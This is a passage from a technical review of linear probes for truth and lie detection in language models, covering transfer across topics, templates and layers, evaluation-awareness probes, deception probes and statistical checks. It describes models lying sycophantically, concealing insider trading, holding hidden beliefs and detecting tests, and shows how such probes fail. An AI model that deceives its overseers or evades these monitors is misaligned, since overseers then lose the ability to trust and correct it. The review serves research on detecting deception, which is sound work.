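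| Training method | Factual statements on an unseen topic | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Method based on t_G | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search (no truth labels) | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did as well as the method based on t_G on unseen topics, but it was 15 percentage points worse on the role-play replies. A researcher who tested only new topics would have had no reason to prefer either probe. Holding out one topic in six is therefore a weak test of generality if the statements all have the same form.

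The fix is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Bürger and colleagues say they tested a limited number of statement types and role-play scenarios, and that testing other statements might reveal further structure that differs between models. They claim universality only for the two dimensions they found.

### From single statements to whole tasks

Liu and colleagues first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. They then tested the probes on eight other datasets, which covered sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries. Accuracy fell from 82% on TruthfulQA to 54% on the other datasets for logistic regression, and from 77% to 51% for the difference of means, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

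Two comparisons in the same experiment help explain this drop. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the entire model to judge truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and its accuracy fell from 80% on TruthfulQA to 57% on the other datasets. A classifier far more flexible than a single direction hardly helped, which suggests that the problem was the training questions. When they asked the model directly whether each answer was correct or wrong, its accuracy was 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets, so the model had some usable information about those other answers that the probe missed.

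Liu and colleagues then trained on more than 40 datasets at once and tested on kinds of task absent from the training data. Accuracy rose from about 55% to about 70%. Variety in the training data mattered much more than quantity, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance. They take this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, the boundary at right angles to a truth direction. The increase does suggest that varied tasks share something, but a boundary that still misjudges about three answers in ten on new tasks is far from reliable and is not universal in the strict sense.

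Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had three models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, answer questions from seven datasets. Three of the datasets tested general knowledge, with or without a passage to read. The other four covered SimpleQA's short factual questions, biology, simple arithmetic and longer mathematical word problems.

 A language model then judged whether each answer was correct, and the team trained a separate probe on the activations for each dataset.

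Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, worked on each other's datasets. Probes transferred badly between most other pairs of datasets, and biology and mathematics were separate from the rest. Most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

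They call a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, even a cosine of 0.3 would be far more than expected by chance. The failures of transfer are better evidence for their view than the angles.

Performance again dropped substantially when the probe was trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem of using such a probe on a new task. With one cautious method, the probe accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but it recognized only 24% of correct ones.

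### Do more capable models have more general directions?

The tests differ in their models as well as their questions, and a stronger model may represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight Llama models. For each of the six topics from Bürger and colleagues, the study trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in the two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, on four in the 13-billion and 8-billion models, and on all six in the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the model rather than the probe.

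The definition of success is lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts. If the results on the six topics were independent coin tosses, at least four would come out above 0.5 about a third of the time. The chance of all six doing so would be less than 2%, as would the chance of none. The result for the smallest models therefore looks more like a reversed ranking than an absence of information. A long t_P would produce such a reversal. The eight models also differ in size, generation and training, so the trend doesn't show which of these matters.

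In another test, Bao and colleagues found broad transfer. Probes trained on simple statements worked on multiple-choice and trivia questions in Llama 3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those same questions. Azizian and colleagues also found transfer between sets of factual questions, and their clearest failures of transfer involved biology and mathematics, so the two papers' results conflict less than they may seem to.

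Lying differs from factual error, and progress in detecting one form of lying may not carry over to another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models given extra training to hold hidden beliefs, which their written reasoning confirmed. Both activation probes did much worse on these models. Because the models differed as well as the kind of lie, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. But it shows that a trend across 31 models can depend on how the lies were produced.

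### What does a failed transfer prove?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe's failure to generalize doesn't rule out a general truth direction. If a probe trained on biology fails on arithmetic, its direction is not general, but another direction could still work for both. Training on biology alone doesn't favor a general direction over one that works only for biology. In the example with t_G and t_P, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, even though t_G works on both.

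To test this, Ying and colleagues assembled five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong

The first four sets had about 1,200 statements each, and the ethical set had 4,000 examples. Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, a model answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label a true statement as the lie. They also used existing tests in which a model deceives to reach a goal, for example by concealing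 insider trading.

In the main model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best separate probe. Its test items were absent from its training data but came from the same domains.

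The probes perform close to chance on the expectation-inverted set, whichever way its statements are labeled. One could object to the set's labels because Marks and Tegmark define truth as factual accuracy and exclude lies told on instruction. But if true statements counted as true again, an AUROC of 0.55 would become 0.45, which is just as close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

It is less certain why probes transfer worse between truth and lying than among the five kinds of truth. The two kinds of lying differ from the five kinds of truth in their prompts as well as their content, since one adds a user's biography and the other adds an instruction to be dishonest. Poulis and colleagues found that instructions alone can change how well a truth direction works. Ying and colleagues also chose their layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, so the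 good results there may be slightly inflated.

Further training seems to affect how well a direction found in one domain works in another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four kinds of truth other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, before its training as a chatbot, and 0.62 in the chat version. Two Qwen models showed a similar loss of alignment only when the team penalized large probe weights more heavily.

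These results are a reason not to infer generality from a probe's success on a narrow set of questions, since the probe may rely on a feature that correlates with truth only in that set. If the probe fails on another set, a general direction may still exist, because the probe may have missed a direction that works on both. Researchers could argue that no general direction exists for a given group of domains only if a probe trained on all of them together also failed.

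By that standard, the experiments of Azizian and colleagues contain evidence against their conclusion. When they trained one probe on all seven tasks, it performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, so one direction does work reasonably well on all of the tasks.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Probes sometimes transfer very well between tasks whose directions have low cosines, which is puzzling. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs such as definitional and empirical truth. Yet a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

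The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. In their data, the activations varied appreciably along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. Along the thousands of others, two probes can have very different weights without this affecting how they classify anything. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the test data vary more:

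cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If every dimension varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

Suppose one probe has weights (1, 1) and another has (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two numbers they read vary independently in the test data, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8. The probes give the second number opposite signs, but it varies so much less than the first that they rank most items in a similar order.

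The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test items. A probe's score is a dot product, so the top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations.

This explains why the measure predicts transfer. Suppose probe B comes from the test domain and separates true from false almost perfectly there. If probe A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A will also separate them well. If the correlation is zero, A will usually do little better than guessing, and if it is strongly negative, A will rank the items backwards. Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted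 for at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine accounted for between 1% and 55%.

An R² of 0.98 is less surprising given that the measure compares two probes' scores on the same items that define the transfer test. The measure also requires a good probe for the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict how a probe will do on questions without labels. Here it mainly shows that near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate representations. The modest correlation of 0.59 that Azizian and colleagues found may reflect a poor measure of similarity, as Ying and colleagues argue.

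The similarity also depends on the test data. In the example above, if the first number had variance 1 and the second had variance 9, the same two probes would have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.8. Two directions can be nearly equivalent on one question set and opposed on another, so they can be called "the same" only for a specified set of questions.

### Is a fitted direction one representation?

Ying and colleagues show that one direction can work on all their domains. This can be true even if the model does not have one general representation of truth.

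A single probe can work well on several tasks even if the model has no general representation of correctness. Suppose a model has seven unrelated features, each of which tracks correctness on one of seven tasks, and the features lie along perpendicular directions. On each task, correct and incorrect answers differ by an average of 4 units along that task's direction. The scatter is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction and 0.5 along each of the other six. A probe for that task alone has an AUROC above 0.99. Adding the seven directions together gives a single probe for all the tasks. The difference between correct and incorrect answers is still 4, but the variance rises from 1 to 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the summed probe has an AUROC of about 0.96 on every task.

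Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They took this as evidence that the probes' directions barely overlap. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones.

Testing the probe on an eighth task would distinguish the two possibilities better. In the imagined model, the summed probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a task with its own perpendicular feature, because nothing in the sum responds to that feature. If the model had a general representation and the probe had found it, the probe should work on the new task without further training. Failure on the new task would not rule out a general representation, because a probe trained on seven tasks might have missed it. But if one exists, adding more varied training tasks should make it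 easier to find.

The evidence from new tasks is mixed. Liu and colleagues did better on unfamiliar tasks when they trained on more kinds of data, which supports some shared structure. But their accuracy was only about 70%, so many features could still be task-specific. Azizian and colleagues' probes did substantially worse on each task left out of training, and the probes trained on four kinds of truth reached only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the Llama 70B chat model.

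Ying and colleagues also looked for several directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each was accurate across all the domains. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked on one domain and were close to chance on the rest. In a separate experiment, they erased the information that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth. New probes for other domains still worked perfectly on their own data, but transferred to some domains and failed on others.

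These experiments are evidence against a single representation that carries all the information about truth. They fit the view of Ying and colleagues that directions of different generality coexist, some useful for every tested domain, some for a few and some for only one. They leave open whether the broadest directions reflect a representation of truth that the model itself uses, or are sums of narrower directions that a probe can form because it has labels from every domain. A successful joint probe shows that one direction separates true from false in all the domains used to train it. Showing that the model has one general representation would take more evidence, starting with success on domains left out of training.

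## What does a single prompt template leave undecided?

In the geography study, the researchers recorded activations at the final "Answer:" of their only template. The model computes its next word there, so the activations probably carry information about that word. The direction the researchers interpreted as representing the right answer might only separate an upcoming "yes" from an upcoming "no". Asking about chemistry instead of geography wouldn't settle this, because under the same template the right answer and the next word would still be the same whenever the model answered correctly.

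### What the data cannot separate

Suppose that under template k, the step from the average of the no-questions to the average of the yes-questions is

g + d_k,

where g is common to all templates and d_k arises only under template k. The researchers measure a step of (2, 1) under their one template. If g is (2, 1) and d_k is zero, the pattern belongs to the concept and would appear under any wording. If g is zero and d_k is (2, 1), the pattern exists only under this wording. It could also be a mixture, such as (2, 0) from g and (0, 1) from d_k. All of these fit the data exactly. With thousands of questions the researchers could measure (2, 1) more precisely, but neither more questions nor a better probe would tell them how to divide it.

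A template also adds something to the activations of every text it surrounds, whichever class the text belongs to. Call this b_k. When both classes share a template, b_k is part of both averages and disappears when we subtract one from the other. But suppose that one class comes with template 1 and the other with template 2. Leaving out the d terms, the step is then

g + b₁ − b₂.

A probe could separate these classes perfectly even if g were zero, because it would only have to tell the two templates apart.

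If both classes share a prompt template, the probe separates them by the concept or by something that follows from it, such as the next word, but it may not work with another wording. If the template's wording differs between the classes, the probe may not detect the concept even in the setting where researchers tested it.

### The same statements with and without an instruction

Poulis and colleagues tested what happens to truth directions when the statements stay the same but their shared template changes. They used nine tasks. Three involved recalling facts about cities: a single fact, a negated fact, and two facts joined by "and". Three involved counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and three were sums with one, two or three operations. Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The wrong sums were off by at most 10 so that the errors weren't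 obvious.

The team presented the statements alone and with each of four instructions. One instruction asked whether the statement was correct, another asked whether it was "TRUE or FALSE", and the other two asked whether the model could evaluate it. In all four cases, "Answer:" followed the statement. The team trained a separate probe for each task, template and layer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model studied, the directions found for recalled facts with an instruction were almost perpendicular to those found without one. For counting and arithmetic, the two were more alike, but only in the last layers. Any two of the four instructions gave closely aligned directions, despite their different wording. A researcher who compared only these instructions would have concluded that the template has little effect, so the variety of templates matters more here than their number.

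Ying and colleagues showed, for different kinds of truth, that probes with low cosine similarity can still rank items in much the same order, so transfer is a better test than cosine similarity. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and applied them to statements with an instruction. The probes for single facts and their negations failed badly at certain layers, the counting probes lost much of their performance throughout, and the arithmetic probes got worse without collapsing.

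The instructions also changed how well a direction found on one task worked on another. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to recalled facts when the statements were presented alone, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 with the instructions. The template therefore partly determines whether arithmetic and geography share a truth direction in this model. In the two Gemma models, instructions mainly helped probes trained on the counting tasks, so the effect of a template may differ between model families.

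### What in the template made the difference?

Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effect of the question before the statement from that of the "Answer:" after it. Ending the prompt with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" made little difference, so the colon was not responsible. When they kept the question and dropped "Answer:", the directions were highly aligned with those for bare statements, so the question alone did not produce the effect.

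Without "Answer:", the last token is the full stop of the statement. In the control with "Answer.", the last token is also a full stop, but it comes one word after the statement has ended. Much of the change may therefore come from measuring at the point where the model has to respond to the statement instead of at the statement's end. If so, the truth direction at the end of the statement is more stable than the perpendicular directions suggest, and the model has a second truth direction at the point where it prepares its answer.

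That cannot be the whole explanation, because the team also tried a template that began with "Green table running bright." and ended with "Answer:". This template turned the direction away from the one for bare statements, though less than the instructions did, and transfer between tasks stayed about the same as without a template. So asking the model to evaluate the statement does seem to have an effect of its own.

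None of the templates asked whether the statement was false, so the correct reply to a true statement was always affirmative, either "yes" or "true". The close agreement between instructions could therefore reflect a direction for truth or a direction for affirmative replies, much as in the geography study.

### The layer and the difficulty of the task

Most earlier studies of truth directions chose one layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues show that this choice can greatly affect the results. A probe trained on simple city facts was almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, and it worked on negated statements only from the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction t_G for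 about 10%. At layer 12 both accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P.

Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional pattern at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pattern belongs to a transitional stage of the model's processing. This restricts the earlier finding to a range of layers without contradicting it.

Difficulty had a similar effect. Probes were almost perfect on statements about two cities, which a model can check one at a time. With three cities, the AUROC dropped to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more. On lists of five, a probe trained on two cities reached 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Even a probe trained on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 on them when the template included a question about whether the sum was correct.

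A probe may perform poorly on hard sums because the model has not worked them out. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so they cannot rule this out. Their harder statements are also longer, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate.

### Other text around the statement

A template is only one kind of text that can surround a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before the statement they probed. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere implies that its shortest day is in December, not June. A good truth probe should respond to a relevant premise like this one and ignore an irrelevant one.

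To measure this, they divided the shift caused by an irrelevant text by the shift caused by the real premise:

error = |p(after irrelevant text) − p(alone)| / |p(after premise) − p(alone)|.

Here p is the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. If the real premise raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated sentence raises it from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.5.

The experiments covered two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo, an open research model. In the smaller Llama, a logistic regression probe trained without premises responded sensibly to relevant ones. On school science questions, it gave an average probability of 0.78 to statements the premise supported and 0.24 to those it contradicted, compared with 0.50 when there was no premise. But the error was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 when random characters replaced the premise's letters, so meaningless text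 moved the output about as far as real evidence did.

Training the probe on statements with premises lowered these errors to 0.58 and 0.52. The ratio exaggerates the problem for items on which the real premise has little effect, because the divisor is then close to zero. Schouten and colleagues limited this by leaving out extreme values. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changes truth directions more than random context does. Both results can be right, because the 2026 paper compared the two kinds of context only at the final layer and measured the direction itself, whereas Schouten and colleagues measured a probe's output.

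In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) found no rule for telling from a template's meaning whether it will distort a measurement. They compared bare texts with 20 templates written for four tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, and five templates made of random words. On toxic comments and film reviews, nearly any added text, even random words, improved the probes for BERT, while the probes for GPT-2 got worse. Templates that suited the task were not consistently better than templates that didn't. BERT and GPT-2 are small models from 2018 and 2019, so the details may not apply to current ones, but a researcher who considers a template neutral would have to test that.

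### When the information itself is missing

Most of these experiments trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another. If the probe fails, a different direction might still work for the new wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by training new probes on the altered text, so a low score means that no probe of that type could find the information.

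They altered the statements themselves by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranging the words like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. They tested ten models from four families.

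On simple true and false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 before any change to the statements. It fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets, and it fell just as much on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered it sharply without making the text less probable. Negation made no difference, which supports the view that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of their training.

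Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training data. But the decline was about twenty times as steep in the 70-billion-parameter Llama as in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so the effect is not uniform across language models. Some of the alterations may remove information as well as familiarity. A typing error can turn a city's name into a different name, and the team used automatic translation, which introduces mistakes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a truth signal can depend on surface form, but weaker evidence about the cause.

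### When one class looks like a test

Researchers who study evaluation awareness ask whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. They usually train a probe to distinguish questions in benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, from messages that people have sent to chatbots. The two classes are also written differently, since benchmark questions come in fixed layouts, often with four lettered options, and people rarely write to a chatbot that way.

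In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a two-by-two design to separate whether a prompt is a test from how it is formatted. Tests and ordinary requests each appear in a benchmark format and a casual one. She used a language model to rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. For casual tests, she took the opening turns from MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can follow a conversation.

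She first trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests. She then trained another on all four groups, so that the format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
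| Ordinary requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's labels depended almost entirely on format. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every casual test. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and casual requests used for training. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests as tests when she rewrote them in formal academic language without changing their layout. The results were nearly the same at every layer she reports.

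The algebra for affirmative and negated statements also applies here, with the effect of being a test replacing t_G and the effect of benchmark format replacing t_P. In the usual training data, tests always come in benchmark format and ordinary requests never do, so the probe classifies an ordinary request in benchmark format as a test if the effect of format is larger than the effect of being a test. If the data contains equal numbers of all four groups (tests and ordinary requests, each with and without benchmark format), the effect of format cancels out of the difference of means, leaving only the effect of being a test.

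The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that better training data can greatly reduce a probe's reliance on format. It is less clear whether the second probe detects tests. The tests and the ordinary requests came from different datasets, and Devbunova held out individual items for testing but not whole datasets. The probe could therefore have learned to recognize MuTual's dialogues, or the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Nothing in the first line of a conversation marks it as a test, and Devbunova partly concedes this by calling this group an approximation. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although researchers built these collections of harmful requests for testing.

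Devbunova's result concerns what the usual training data can show. She examined only linear probes in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and does not claim that models lack a representation of being tested.

### How much does the system prompt matter?

Studies of deception often use differently worded prompts for the honest and deceptive classes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses default system prompts that tell a model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. It then gives the model the same factual statement after each prompt and trains a probe to tell which prompt came before it. It leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.

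They trained 2,000 such probes with different pairs of system prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens, and tested them on honest and deceptive replies from other datasets. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in the scores among these choices:

| Share of variance explained by | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
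| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

For example, suppose one pair of prompts gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 at two layers, and another gives 0.80 and 0.82 at the same layers. The prompt pairs' averages differ by 0.20 and the layers' averages by 0.02. Since the calculation squares these differences, the choice of prompt pair explains 99% of the variance.

Such shares depend on which options the researchers try. If we add an early layer to this example where both probes score 0.50, the prompts' share drops to 27% and the layer's rises to 60%. Natarajan and colleagues generated 57 pairs of system prompts, covering many kinds of deception and some behaviour that isn't deceptive. In the Gemma model they tried only three layers, all between the middle and about three quarters of the way through. Their figures show that the wording mattered far more than the other choices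 within those ranges, but we can't conclude from them that layers matter little in general.

The choice of prompts could still reverse a conclusion. On one dataset, in which models contradict facts they know, the default prompts gave a probe with an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A pair of prompts about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the test results, so the higher figure is somewhat optimistic. But a researcher who used only the default prompts might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for this kind of lie.

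### Training on several styles

If a probe learns the quirks of one wording, training it on several may help. Kumar (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 models in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The basic data were factual questions with a system prompt that asked for either honest or false answers. Kumar then had the models answer in eight new styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. In the largest model (27 billion parameters), a probe trained on the basic data had an AUROC of 0.993 in the original style but averaged 0.485 across the new ones.

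Kumar next added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.979 in a 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar presents this as evidence that probes fail on new styles because their training data is narrow.

Most of the recovery in the larger model seems to come from a change of layer. For the experiment with added styles, Kumar selected layer 34 instead of 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on the basic data already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the added styles account for a gain of about 0.06, mainly on sarcastic and Shakespearean answers. Natarajan and colleagues found a much smaller effect of layer, perhaps because they did not test their probes on new styles.

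Adding styles also did not remove the difference between the system prompts. In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes trained on the basic data detected failed and successful lies about equally well, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models tested. They were responding to the instruction or to some state it produced, such as an intention to deceive, and not to whether the answer was false. Kumar acknowledges that the probes trained on several styles may likewise have learned a more robust way to recognize the system prompt. Varying the style can therefore help a direction generalize to new styles without clarifying what it represents.

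### Random labels as a control

Researchers also use checks that need no new templates, including one for whether a probe has learned the task by itself, with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's label.

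A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

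*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The control may therefore be trivial and unlike language.

A control task is uninformative for a truth probe when each statement occurs once and has its own random label, because no probe can then predict the labels of new statements. A probe can do well on a control task only if the same units, such as common words, occur in both the training and the test data.

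The random labels in a control have to depend on whatever the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states, taken from successive points in its written reasoning, would lead it to the right answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the success rate there but removed any other information from the labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had learned more than position.

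The same method would work for templates, by shuffling the labels within each one. In the usual data on evaluation awareness, shuffling within each format would not change any labels, because every benchmark question has the label "test" and every casual request has the label "ordinary". The control would do as well as the real probe, so the selectivity would be zero.

### Classifiers that see only the text

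A surface-form baseline tests more directly whether the wording alone predicts the labels. Researchers train a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations and compare its performance with the probe's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of unsafe requests, used four such baselines. Three used counts of single words, of words and adjacent pairs, or of short character sequences, and the fourth used only the length of the prompt.

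Such baselines can do surprisingly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes to sort questions into six levels of thinking, from recall upwards. A classifier based on word counts was right 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The probes did better still, but much of the information they needed was already in the questions' vocabulary.

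*Structured but Silent* (2026) made the comparison harder by testing on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. Its probes predicted the abilities a request requires with 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers. This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary requests, because relying on the obvious words would have lowered the probes' accuracy.

A probe that beats a baseline has used something the baseline could not. That may be the concept, or a surface feature that word counts miss, such as layout or word order. The baseline also needs all the text that the model received. Kumar's text classifier had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, far below the probes. But it evidently didn't receive the system prompts, which would have revealed the classes immediately, so its low score doesn't show that the probes worked without them.

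Neither check tests whether a direction would still separate the classes under a different template. In the geography study, the words around the questions are the same for both classes, so a text classifier gains nothing from them. Shuffling the labels within the only template just tests whether the probe can separate the classes at all. The study could pass both checks with a direction that separates only an upcoming "yes" from an upcoming "no". To rule this out, the researchers could ask for the letter A or B instead, with A meaning "yes" for a random half of the questions and "no" for the rest. If the original direction still separated the yes-questions from the no-questions, it could not depend only on the next word.

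## How many questions are enough?

The geography study asked each model only 24 questions, and changing the answers to A and B would not increase that number. So few questions cause four problems, each of which needs its own remedy: scores are imprecise, a probe can fit its training data by luck, a plot can show patterns in noise, and two unrelated models can look almost identical.

### The range around a score

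Suppose a probe classifies 18 of 20 held-out statements correctly, meaning statements that the researchers did not use to compute the direction. They want to know how the probe would do on all the statements of this kind that they could have written, and another 20 might have given 15 correct, or 20. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n items is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here runs from 77% to 103%. If the probe had classified all 20 correctly, the interval would have no width at all, as if 20 statements could prove that the probe never makes a mistake.

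Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations of language models, for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and the formula did worse with fewer. They recommend either a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

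For 18 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. A Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand gives the same range. If the accuracy stayed at 90%, the interval would narrow to 85%–93% with 200 statements and 89%–91% with 2,000. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

A score of 18 out of 20 is good evidence that the activations contain some information about the label in the tested setting, because a probe that guessed would do at least that well only about once in 5,000 attempts. But twenty items are too few to tell whether the probe will be wrong about one new statement in 30 or nearly one in three.

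An AUROC can look more precise than it is because it is computed over pairs. Twelve yes-questions and twelve no-questions make 144 pairs, but there are only 24 questions. If a fixed probe's scores were unrelated to the answers, its AUROC on 24 new questions would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so values between about 0.26 and 0.74 would be unremarkable.

Comparing probes requires even more care. Suppose one probe gets 18 of 20 statements right and another gets 15, missing the same two plus three more. The probes differ on only three statements. If they were equally good, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time, so the gap between 90% and 75% is little evidence that one is better. Testing both probes on the same statements still helps, because a hard statement tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less. A formula in *Adding Error Bars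 to Evals* (Miller, 2024) implies that pairing two sets of scores by question halves the variance of the difference if the sets have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

### Questions that come in groups

All these intervals assume that the items are independent. The geography study might include questions on whether Lima is in Peru, whether Peru is in South America and whether Peru borders Chile. If a model has learned little about Peru, the probe may fail on all three, so they provide less evidence than three independent questions would.

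Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes such groups into account:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

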